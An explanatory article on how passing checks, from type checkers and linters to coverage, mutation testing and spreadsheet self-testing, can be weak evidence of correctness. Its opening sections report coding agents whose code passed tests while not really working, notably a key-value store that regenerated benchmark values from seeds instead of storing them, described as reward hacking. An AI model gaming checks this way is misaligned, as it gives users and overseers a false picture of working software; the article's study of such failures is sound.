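# How people and AI agents mistake weak checks for full verification

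## What a passing check can and cannot show

Software developers usually run checks on a program instead of proving it correct, and so do the AI systems that now write much of the code. A check is any procedure that examines a piece of work and returns pass or fail. Compilers, tests, AI models that grade answers, and programs that examine mathematical proofs are all checks. Some checks let almost no wrong work through and others let most of it through, but both kinds report a pass in the same way.

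At the AI Conference in 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica described a coding agent that had made a key-value store about six times faster. A coding agent is an AI model that edits code and runs commands by itself until it reports that it is done. A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a name, the key, so that a program can retrieve it later. The faster version passed its tests even though it had stopped storing the data (reported in Lorica, 2026, *One question I'd ask every team building agents*).

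*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) gives a first-hand account of code that passed its correctness checks without storing the values it was given. The team's system, Jitskit, runs coding agents in a loop in which they propose a design, write it, test it for correctness, measure its speed and try again. After about twelve rounds without progress, throughput jumped sixfold. The test data came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark that computes each value from the key and a small seed. The agent's new code kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a test read it. The recomputed bytes matched those written, so the checks passed. The team's YCSB runs use 250 million 100-byte values, or 25 gigabytes. The seeds alone would need 4 gigabytes, and the whole workload now fitted in memory. A human reviewer, surprised by the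 gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that should have been fetching data.

The team had chosen key-value stores partly because checking correctness only requires comparing bytes, since a read must return whatever the last write stored. They thought this check was "simple enough that an LLM agent cannot get away with pseudo-optimizations".

The check compared the store against a specification, which is a statement, written or only intended, of what a piece of work should do. Verification means establishing that work meets its specification, so it is always relative to that specification. The store was correct by the written rule about reads and writes, on the benchmark's data, but useless for what anyone wants from a database.

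A test consists of an input and a rule for judging the output, which testers call an oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, compare real oracles with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Nobody has one outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts. In general, it cannot be both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore defines an oracle more loosely, as a tool that helps a person decide and sometimes points to the wrong decision.

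A false pass occurs when a check passes although the work is wrong. The literature has two opposite names for it. In imbus' *false negative result*, an entry from the standard ISTQB glossary for software testers, finding a defect is the positive outcome, so a missed defect is a false negative. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a study of how well language models write oracles, treats acceptance as the positive outcome and so calls a false pass a false positive. The term "false pass" avoids this ambiguity.

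### How wrong work gets through

The most familiar reason a passing check misses a fault is that it tries too few inputs. In another Jitskit run, the agent changed how the store overwrites a value with one of the same size. After that, about one in 225 million reads returned a half-written value. A test that makes a million reads would miss this fault more than 99% of the time. The team's suite, which made as many as 1.07 billion observations, caught it.

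Spot-checking a document runs into the same arithmetic, which *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) sets out for AI-generated texts. Take a document with *n* claims, *f* of them false, from which a reader draws *b* at random and recognises any false one. Writing C(*n*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *n*, the document passes with probability

C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*).

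If 2 of a document's 40 claims are false and a reader audits 5 at random, the chance of missing both errors is 76%. Auditing 20 claims still misses both 24% of the time. If the document grows to 80 claims with the same two errors and the reader still audits five, the chance of missing both rises to 88%. Passing the same audit can therefore be weaker evidence that a longer document is free of errors.

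Testing more inputs does not help when the expected result is itself wrong. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* uses a program that should return the largest number in a list. Given the list 5, 2, 10, one faulty oracle accepts 20 as the answer. A rule requiring only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list would make the same mistake. The rule reads plausibly, but it omits the requirement that the result be in the list.

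Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that when an agent misreads a specification and writes its own tests, it bases both the program and the expected results on the same misreading, so the code and tests agree but both are wrong. Having a second agent write the tests removes the problem only if that agent does not pick up the mistake by reading the first one's code or notes.

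A check may also pass because it never runs the faulty code, or because it runs that code without revealing the fault. Course slides by Praphamontripong (2026) at the University of Virginia list four conditions for a test to reveal a fault: the test must run the faulty code; running it must put the program into a wrong state; the wrong state must carry through to the output or final state; and the tester must look at a part of the result that is wrong. The slides use a loop that starts at position 1 of a list instead of position 0. Suppose the program counts zeros. On the list 4, 0, 6, it skips the 4 and returns 1, which is right. On 0, 4, 6, it skips the zero and returns 0, which is wrong. Both tests run the faulty line, so a line-coverage report would not distinguish them. A test that checks only whether the program finishes without crashing would pass on either list.

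Liu and colleagues found that one of their stores dropped writes once a search through its index had run past 64 slots. According to a comment in the code, this "should be extremely rare", and no test in the suite reached the code that handled it.

The remaining problem is omissions in the specification. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, including Stoica, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that people tend to confuse. The *requirement gap* is between what people want and the requirements they write down. The *model gap* is between the conditions the check assumes and the conditions in which the work will run ("model" here means a model of the environment, not an AI model). The key-value store had both gaps. Nobody had written that it must store whatever values its users supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. Better test data would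 have narrowed only the model gap, and writing down the requirement would not have made the test data less predictable. A longer run would not have exposed the trick either, because the code could recompute any further values from the same generator.

The model gap is easy to confuse with a shortage of inputs, but the two need different remedies. On a trace of real traffic from Meta, Jitskit's agent dropped the hash function that normally spreads keys across a table and used the keys directly as positions. This worked because the keys in that trace were dense whole numbers, but it would have failed on text keys or widely spaced numbers. Rerunning the same traffic would not have exposed the flaw. The shortcut failed a test that scrambled the keys, and restoring a real hash reduced throughput by 17%.

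Both gaps can close when the task is small enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose only requirement is to add every pair of 8-bit numbers correctly, modulo 256. A test can try all 65,536 pairs, though it would not measure the circuit's speed or power consumption. They argue that for software in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed, even with a formal proof, because a proof covers only the requirements and conditions written into it.

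### How much a pass should change one's mind

All of these causes raise one number, the probability that the check passes on wrong work. What a pass is worth depends on how that number compares with the probability of passing on correct work:

odds of correctness after a pass = odds before × P(pass if correct) / P(pass if wrong)

The odds are the probability that the work is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a 50% chance of being right means odds of 1. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a pass doesn't change the odds. Doctors use the same rule to interpret test results, as *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains, and *Odds Law* (2026) derives it for AI systems whose answers go through a verifier.

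Suppose a piece of work has an even chance of being right, and a check passes 95% of correct work and 80% of wrong work. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so a pass raises the probability that the work is correct from 50% to only about 54%. If the check passed just 5% of wrong work, the ratio would be 19 and a pass would raise the probability to 95%. The two checks are hard to tell apart from the outside because both pass nearly all correct work. The table gives the same calculation for other starting probabilities.

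| Probability correct before the check | After a pass, if 80% of wrong work passes | After a pass, if 5% of wrong work passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 68% |
| 50% | 54% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

The bottom row partly explains why people still trust weak checks. Someone who runs the weak check on work that is usually good will find that about nine in ten passes were deserved, and may credit the check, even though the share of good work was nearly as high before the check ran.

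An 80% false-pass rate may look like a number chosen to make the point. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measured such rates for automatic graders of the kind used in training language models, and some were higher. A grader that looked only for the right field names in a structured software command passed 437 of 500 wrong ones, or 87%. Even if it passed every correct command, a pass would lift an even chance only to 53%. Requiring an exact match brought the false passes to zero. For program code, a grader that accepted answers printed to the screen passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Inspecting the value the program returned cut that to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to none. (None in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

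These rates depend on which wrong work is checked, which limits how well they apply to other settings. For ordinary programs, developers can estimate the rate by mutation testing, which means planting small bugs and counting how many the tests detect. But an agent that rewrites its code until the check passes discards the mistakes the check catches, so any errors left are ones the check misses. The formula still holds, but P(pass if wrong) must be the rate for the code the agent ends up with, which may be far higher than any rate estimated from planted bugs.

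Adding more checks helps less than one would hope because their errors are usually not independent. If they were, the checks' ratios would multiply, and eighteen of the weak checks would match the strict one. If the checks are instead eighteen runs of the same deterministic test, each run after the first multiplies the ratio by 1 and adds no evidence. Most real collections of tests fall between these two cases because one author wrote all the tests from the same understanding of the task.

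A correct program can also pass tests that would have missed faults. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small, correct services to see which tests would catch them. The builder's own tests missed subtle interactions. A verifier working in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, caught significantly more faults, and using a model from a different company as the verifier did not improve on this. The study is small, but it separates whether a program is correct from whether its tests would have caught a fault, two questions that are easy to confuse when the tests pass.

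### Misreading a pass and gaming a check

People do not do this arithmetic when a check passes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, and researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

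*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters set the error rate, so it does not carry over to daily practice, and a suggested rating is not quite a pass/fail check. Still, ten correct suggestions were enough to build that trust, and expertise only partly protected against it.

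Misreading a pass means taking it to show more than the check could, while gaming a check means producing work to get a pass while defeating the check's purpose. The cases that follow are about misreading, although some are borderline, as is the key-value store. Krentsel and colleagues class the key-value store as reward hacking, their term for a search that settles on bad work because a gap in the requirements or test conditions makes it score well. This requires neither deception nor intent by the agent. They also describe two programs with the same hidden timing bug. In one, the bug is an ordinary oversight that the tests happen to miss. In the other, an agent removed the locks that prevented the bug because the program ran faster without them. Only the second is reward hacking, but anyone who takes either program's pass as proof that it is safe has misread the pass.

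## How many bugs compilers, linters and test suites catch

Researchers have measured how often the checks that are easiest to run, such as compilers, linters and test suites, pass code that contains real bugs. They usually collect bugs that programmers have already fixed, then run the check on the code as it stood just before each fix.

### Type checkers

A compiler translates a program into a form a computer can run, and rejects programs that break the rules of the language. In many languages those rules cover types, the kinds of value a variable may hold, such as numbers or text. A type checker determines whether each operation receives the kind of value it accepts, without running the program.

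JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, has no built-in type checker. *To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) gives the example of a function meant to add two numbers. If a programmer passes it the number 3 and the text "0", JavaScript turns the 3 into text, joins the two and prints "30". Once the programmer declares that both inputs must be numbers, a type checker reports the mistake.

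Microsoft's TypeScript and Facebook's Flow add type checking to JavaScript. To find out how many bugs they could have stopped, Gao and colleagues drew 400 fixed bugs at random from public GitHub projects. For each bug, they read the report and the fix, then added type declarations to the buggy code around the lines that the fix changed. A bug counted as detectable if the checker then reported an error there. The declarations also had to be consistent with a correct version of the program, because a false declaration could make the checker report an error for any bug.

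Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 18.5%. They caught mostly the same bugs, so using both raised the total only to 63. TypeScript would have missed 22 of its 60 before version 2.0, which added an option that forces programmers to declare where a value may be missing.

Of the bugs that neither checker could detect, 78% were failures to implement the specification. The code performed valid operations on the right kinds of values, but not the operations the specification called for. Another common cause was text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address, since a type checker usually accepts any text where the program needs text.

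The 15% figure probably understates how much type checkers help programmers as they write code. The sample contains only bugs that developers had committed to a shared repository, often after testing and review, so it leaves out type errors that were fixed during typing. An engineering manager at Microsoft found the result shocking in the good sense, and called a change that removed 10% or more of committed bugs "a no-brainer". A type checker can be well worth adopting, but passing it is weak evidence that code is free of bugs, because 85% of the buggy versions in the sample passed.

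A later comparison of JavaScript and TypeScript projects, also titled *To Type or Not to Type*, found no sign that the TypeScript projects had fewer bugs. Bug fixes made up an average of 20.6% of commits in the TypeScript projects and 12.6% in the JavaScript projects. This does not refute the count of 60 in 400, because the two groups of projects may differ in many ways besides language, and a team that looks harder for bugs will fix more of them.

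With AI-written code, researchers can examine first drafts, before anyone has removed the easy errors. In a typical example from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), a small model translating a program from Python called a text-splitting function without arguments, which Python allows and TypeScript does not. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had six open models from 2023 and 2024 attempt 159 small TypeScript problems ten times each. At the lowest randomness setting, 98.1% of the programs by the best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compiled and 82.3% passed all the tests. If every program that failed to compile also failed the tests, the compiler caught about 11% of the failing programs (1.9 of 17.7 percentage points). The same calculation gives between 6% and 18% for the other five models. Learning that one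 of Qwen's programs compiled would have raised the probability that it passed the tests from 82.3% to 83.9%.

These shares are close to Gao's 15%, although they come from first drafts. This may be partly because each task is a single self-contained function, with few chances to pass the wrong kind of value between distant parts of a program. The models are also much weaker than current ones.

Python leaves type declarations optional, which makes errors harder for a type checker to find. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the Python type checkers Mypy and Pyright on code that six models, most of them old, wrote for tasks that require software libraries. Pyright flagged 70% of the faulty programs that Claude 3 wrote for DS-1000, a set of data-science problems using seven libraries. It flagged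 20% on BigCodeBench, which uses 139 libraries. But 39% of the programs flagged on DS-1000 and 68% of those flagged on BigCodeBench had no error.

The team then read 600 failures in which a model had apparently invented a library feature or misused a real one, and estimated that a tool of this kind could plausibly catch at most 48.5% to 77% of them, depending on the benchmark. Some of the rest depended on facts about the input data that were not in the code. Existing tools caught far fewer. On one benchmark, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 19% of the failures, but only 4% for the right reason.

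Repairing code until a checker reports no errors improves it less than the clean report suggests. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave Pyright's findings on Claude 3's DS-1000 programs to another model to fix, the share that ran without an error rose from 73.1% to 80.3%, but the share that gave correct answers rose only from 42.7% to 44.3%. Most of the newly running programs were still wrong. Biagiola and colleagues saw correctness fall when they blocked type errors during generation. CodeLlama-34B's programs compiled 94.9% of the time instead of 92.6%, but passed the tests 46.5% of the time instead of 50.3%. The blocking tool supported only part of TypeScript and so rejected some valid code, which led the model to try odd workarounds until it ran out of time or tokens. The same technique improved correctness when it used a syntax checker that accepted the whole language.

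### Linters and static bug detectors

A linter checks source code for patterns that its makers consider bad, many of which concern style. Static bug detectors, such as SpotBugs, Google's Error Prone and Facebook's Infer, look mainly for patterns that usually mean a bug.

Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, tested such detectors on almost 600 real bugs (*Neural Bug Finding*, 2019). The detectors missed 95.5% of them (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and caught about 27. The tools mostly caught different bugs, so adding a second one helped more than it did with the two type checkers. Some of the missed bugs resembled patterns the detectors already looked for, and a variant of an existing rule would have caught them. Others were specific to the program's purpose. No general rule would catch, for example, a program that gives a discount to customers who don't qualify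 under the shop's policy.

Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that results like the 95.5% depend on the bugs and the method, and that published studies conflict. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* reports a much better result from testing six tools on 192 security vulnerabilities from 27 projects. Single tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining tools reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, but flagged 15 percentage points more functions for someone to inspect. Security vulnerabilities in C are easier for these tools to find because many are memory errors of a few classical kinds, and the tools did worse on the others.

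Rules can also improve. Mehrpour and LaToza turned problems that human reviewers had found in code into rules that a tool could apply. They estimated that static analysis might detect as many as three quarters of all defects, according to the summary in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023). That estimate assumes somebody has written the rules, whereas a clean report from today's linter covers only the rules it already has.

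*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that functional bugs are the most common kind in AI-written code and that static analysis alone cannot deal with them. In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) describe another kind of failure, in which each change is valid by itself but inconsistent with the rest of the project. For example, new code might read a setting that no configuration file defines. Such code can compile and pass its tests, then break on deployment. Standard toolchains rarely catch these failures, so Mothukuri and Parizi propose checking consistency across the whole repository, including its configuration, database schema and dependencies.

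### Test suites and code coverage

A test suite runs the program, so it can catch a discount given to the wrong customer if someone wrote a test for it. Because the catch rate depends on which tests were written, no general figure can be given. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) checked AI-written changes to open-source projects with a static analyzer and the projects' own test suites, then had two doctoral students read them. Some changes passed every test without implementing the fix or feature at all. This happened where the original developers had added no test for the change, so the suite only checked that older behaviour still worked.

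Checks also miss faults in security repairs. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs by seven coding-agent frameworks and confirmed 170 "silent failures", which are security faults that passing tests and a language model's review were not enough to detect.

Because test suites differ so much, developers want to measure how good theirs is, and they usually use code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that run during the tests. Decision coverage is the share of branches taken, so an *if* needs one test where its condition holds and one where it does not. Modified condition coverage is stricter still, because a decision with *n* separate yes-or-no conditions needs 2ⁿ test cases, one for each combination. All three measure which code ran but not whether the tests check the results, so deleting every assertion from a suite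 can leave its coverage unchanged.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults. For five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, they built 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests. They then planted thousands of small faults in each program and counted how many each suite detected.

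Suites with more tests tend both to cover more code and to detect more faults, which inflates the correlation between coverage and fault detection. Across suites of all sizes, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 means that ranking suites by coverage also ranks them perfectly by faults detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation for the date library Joda Time dropped to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the type of coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is useful for finding untested code, but high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. Their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found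 a stronger relationship.

Gopinath and colleagues reached a more favourable result at the same conference. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), they compared many open-source projects, each with its own suite, and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many planted faults a suite would detect. The two results are compatible because the studies addressed different questions. A developer evaluating one project's suite seldom has many others of equal size to compare it with, and usually raises coverage by writing more tests, so controlling for size leaves out much of the developer's work. Holmes and Gopinath later worked together, with others, on Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), which proposed estimating the probability that a suite that meets a given goal will detect a given fault, a measure closer to what someone relying on a pass needs to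 know.

An average can also hide which situations nobody tested. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, collected 14,320 tests written by four language models, including GPT-5.4, for 895 complex Java functions. On average, the tests included over 93% of the relevant true-or-false inputs, but only 38.8% of empty inputs, 34.8% of missing (null) ones and 23.8% of negative numbers. They were weakest on error-handling code, where they scored 0.100 out of 1 for detecting planted changes. Of the tests, 19.7% failed to compile or run successfully, some because the expected result was wrong. Tests with a wrong expected result still add to coverage, because the code runs before the result is checked.

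### Mutation testing

Planted faults can also measure a single project's suite. The idea goes back to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed comparison. Each copy is a mutant. The tool runs the tests on every mutant. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant; if all pass, the mutant survives. The mutation score is

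mutants killed / (mutants made − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original.

Take a function that prices a parcel at 5 euros up to and including 10 kg, and at 8 euros above that:

```python
def shipping_price(weight):
    price = 5
    if weight > 10:
        price = price + 3
    return price
```

A single test, which checks that the price of a 12 kg parcel is 8, runs every line, so statement coverage is 100%. The table shows what six mutants return for that parcel and two others.

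| Change to the program | 12 kg (expects 8) | 4 kg (expects 5) | 10 kg (expects 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weight > 10` to `weight >= 10` | 8 | 5 | 8, killed |
| `weight > 10` to `weight < 10` | 5, killed | 8, killed | 5 |
| `weight > 10` to `True` | 8 | 8, killed | 8, killed |
| `price + 3` to `price - 3` | 2, killed | 5 | 5 |
| `price = 5` to `price = 0` | 3, killed | 0, killed | 0, killed |
| `return price` to `return 0` | 0, killed | 0, killed | 0, killed |

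The 12 kg test kills four of the six mutants, a score of 67%. Adding the 4 kg test completes decision coverage as well, but one mutant still survives. It overcharges only for a parcel of exactly 10 kg, so only a test at that weight kills it. The score also depends on how strictly each test checks the result. If the 12 kg test checked only that the price was above zero, it would kill one mutant out of six, and statement coverage would still be 100%.

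Real bugs are often more complicated than a swapped comparison. DeMillo and colleagues relied on the "coupling effect", the idea that tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple errors in a program will also detect most of the complex ones. *Hints on Test Data Selection* presents this as an empirical principle, with no hope of a proof. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, add the condition that the program is "not pathological". Later textbooks describe a competent programmer, whose program is already close to correct. The key-value store that regenerated its test data instead of storing it was not close to correct, so the theory does not guarantee that tests which kill every small mutant would expose it.

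Tests with a perfect mutation score can still miss a requirement that the programmer forgot. Suppose the shop also refuses parcels over 30 kg, but the programmer left that rule out. No mutant can alter the missing rule, so the 12 kg and 10 kg tests kill all six mutants as before. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the program as written, even where the program and the tests share a mistake.

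Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program, are an old practical objection to mutation testing. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when the count equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference, so no test can kill the mutant. No program can recognise every such case, and sorting the surviving mutants by hand is slow and error-prone. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore counted every mutant that a project's complete suite missed as equivalent. That removed 35% of the mutants for Apache POI and 0.4% for the database HSQLDB. They acknowledge that this overestimates the number of equivalent mutants. It also can't be used to judge the complete suite, which would score 100% by definition.

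The other objection is that mutation testing takes a lot of computing time. One of the programs studied, the Closure compiler, had 30,779 mutants. If its test suite took one minute to run, running it on every mutant would take about three weeks.

Google gave up the mutation score and instead shows surviving mutants to a change's author and reviewers during code review. Its system, described in *Sentinel* (2021), mutates only the code that a developer has just changed and makes at most one mutant for each line that the tests cover. It skips "arid" lines, where developers see no benefit in adding a test. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), it also favours the kinds of mutant that have proved useful before. Even after this filtering, the median change has two surviving mutants, and one change in a hundred has 43 or more. A reviewer can look at two mutants and decide whether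 each one calls for a new test, which also deals with many equivalent mutants without anyone having to classify thousands. However, the filter sometimes suppresses a mutant in a line that matters, so a change that reaches review with no surviving mutants may still contain code that could break without any test failing.

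## Spreadsheet authors and scientists who judge code by its output

Coverage and mutation scores only help people who write tests. Most spreadsheet authors and many scientists who program write none. They enter a formula or run a script, look at the output, and decide whether it seems right. Several experiments have compared people's confidence in that judgement with the errors left in their work.

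### Confident authors and wrong spreadsheets

In an experiment that Brown and Gould published in 1987, nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers each built three spreadsheets from word problems. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, reports that 63% of the 27 spreadsheets (17) contained errors and that every developer made at least one. On average, the developers rated themselves "quite confident" of their accuracy, or four on a five-point scale. Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues, in *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids*, report that 44% of the spreadsheets (12) contained errors. The figures probably differ because the two papers counted different things as errors.

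It is hard to tell how confident someone is from a rating of four out of five, so Panko asked for a probability instead. Eighty business students who had taken a spreadsheet course built a two-year income forecast for a company that sells slow cookers. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 worked in groups of three. They then estimated the chance that they had made an error. Those who worked alone put it at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. The groups put it at 13%, and 27% of them had made one. Working in groups greatly reduced errors but hardly changed confidence. When Panko showed one class these results, well over half of the students who had worked alone raised their hands to say they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet.

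Panko's *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* lists audits of 88 spreadsheets in real use. The audits found errors in 94% of them, even though some of the auditors counted only serious errors.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each formula has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, then a spreadsheet with *N* formulas contains at least one error with probability

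1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

The model solution to one of Panko's tasks had 42 formula cells. At an error rate of 2% per cell, which would feel like careful work to the author, a spreadsheet of that size would contain an error 57% of the time. People do not seem to make this calculation. In Panko's second experiment, students estimated the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5% on average. That would make an error somewhere in 42 cells almost certain (99.6%), yet their estimates for the whole spreadsheet were far lower.

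Building the spreadsheet also made the students more confident. On average, they put the chance of an error at 49% before they began and 38% afterwards. Panko's explanation is that people catch some of their mistakes as they work and conclude that they are good at it. Few authors test a finished spreadsheet, so they rarely learn about the mistakes they missed. Experience alone doesn't correct this. In research that Panko cites, expert bridge players, who analyse each hand afterwards, judge their own accuracy well, while blackjack dealers, who have no need to analyse anything, judge theirs no better than lay people. A study by Reithel and colleagues found that people had the most confidence in long, well-formatted spreadsheets, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

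Panko's second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students built two spreadsheets each. Before starting, 28 of them read that 80% of earlier students had got one task wrong and 40% had got the other wrong. The warned students then put their own chance of an error at 56%, compared with 37% for the rest. After finishing, both groups gave lower estimates, 43% and 31%, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

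Seven of the 28 warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 others (7%). Panko treats this as a real improvement, but the groups were small, and the difference reaches the usual 5% significance level only in a one-sided test. Even if the effect is real, the warned students had no help finding the errors they knew were likely, and three quarters of them still got at least one spreadsheet wrong.

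### Ticking the values that look right

Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and others designed a method that shows spreadsheet authors which formulas they have not yet tested. They called it "What You See Is What You Test" and built it into Forms/3, a research spreadsheet language. When a value looks right, the author ticks a box in the corner of its cell. The system works out which formulas, and which parts of them, produced that value. It then colours the cells' borders from red (untested) through purple to blue (fully tested).

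The colours depend on links between cells. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues) defines a link as running from an expression that gives a cell its value to a place where a formula uses that value. A link counts as validated once it has helped to produce a value that the user ticked. Testing counts as adequate when the user has validated every link.

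Burnett and colleagues give the example of a teacher's grade sheet. The formula calculates the course grade one way if the student's final exam was better than the midterm and another way if it was not. The final-exam mark has four links into this formula, one for each outcome of the comparison and one for its use in each calculation. If the first student did better in the final, ticking that student's course grade validates two of the four links, and the border turns purple. To validate the other two, the teacher must also judge the grade of a student whose final was no better than the midterm. A tick also counts for the cells that supplied the ticked value, so the teacher does not have to tick every intermediate result. If the teacher later edits a formula, the affected borders turn back towards red.

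Unlike ordinary code coverage, this method counts a link only if a person approved a value that the link helped produce. The teacher can also see from the purple border that half of the formula has never produced a grade anyone examined, which would not be apparent from a column of plausible grades.

The first experiment on the method took place in autumn 1999. Karen Rothermel led it, according to Oregon State University's list of the group's studies, *End-User Software Engineering*, and the team presented it in 2000 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. It compared people who tested spreadsheets with the coloured display and people who tested them without it. Burnett and colleagues report that those with the display were significantly more likely to validate every link and did so efficiently, though they had no training in the theory behind the colours. The group with the display was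 also significantly less overconfident, which may be part of why they tested more thoroughly.

This comparison somewhat favours the display, because the colours show exactly the quantity that the experimenters measured, and people who can see their score can work to raise it. It matters more whether the extra testing finds faults, and Burnett and colleagues cite two other studies that suggest it does. In one, people who used the method were significantly more likely to correct faults. In the other, sets of tests that covered every link often detected significantly more faults than random sets did.

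The method's weakness is that the system cannot check whether a tick is right, so ticking a wrong value turns the borders blue just as ticking a right one does. Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues (2003), in *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization*, observed how often people tick wrong values. They planted five faults in each of two spreadsheets and asked ten business students to think aloud while finding them. Five of the students could also mark a value as wrong with an X. The system then shaded the cells that might have caused the wrong value, using a darker colour where a fault was more likely.

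These five students placed 241 ticks, 11 of them (4.6%) on wrong values. None of their X marks was wrong. They seemed to need more certainty to contradict the computer than to agree with it. They often ticked values they were unsure of, and one student ticked a cell "because I think that one's right for now".

The 4.6% is the share of all ticks that were on wrong values, not the false-pass rate, which depends on how many wrong values the students looked at. If most of the values they looked at were right, they could have ticked a large share of the wrong ones and still had a low percentage of wrong ticks.

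Although there were few wrong ticks, four of them, placed by three of the five students, misdirected the shading that was supposed to lead to the fault. One student ticked the weighted midterm mark, whose formula was faulty, and later noticed that the total score was wrong and marked it with an X. Because of the earlier tick, the system shaded the faulty cell no more darkly than its correct neighbours, and the student took more than six minutes to find the fault. Another student, in a similar situation, did nothing for nearly seven minutes. Five students are too few to estimate how common this is, but a wrong tick can clearly steer the search away from an error as well as leave it in place.

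### How scientists check code written by AI

A scientist who asks an AI model for a script is in much the same position as a spreadsheet author, except that the spreadsheet author at least knows what they meant their formula to do. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, collected in a survey in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, most at universities. They had a median of six years' programming experience, and 62% named ChatGPT as their main tool. The team could classify 506 of the accounts.

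| How the researcher judged the result | Share of the 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
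| Asked the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many respondents described several checks. They also depend on what people remembered and chose to write down. Somebody who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the numbers with what they expected. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent mentioned a test suite, so the 2.8% for automated tests may be too low. More importantly, nobody examined the respondents' code for errors, so the survey cannot show how many each kind of check missed.

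How much people relied on running the code depended on the task. Running it was the only check in 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, but in 7 of 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing, where respondents more often added a hand calculation, a textbook example or the output of an older program. For plots, just over half looked at the picture, and one respondent called the result "literally visually validated". Time pressure also mattered. One respondent admitted that as a project grew more complicated, they read the code less and would more often "resort to just running the code and seeing what happens".

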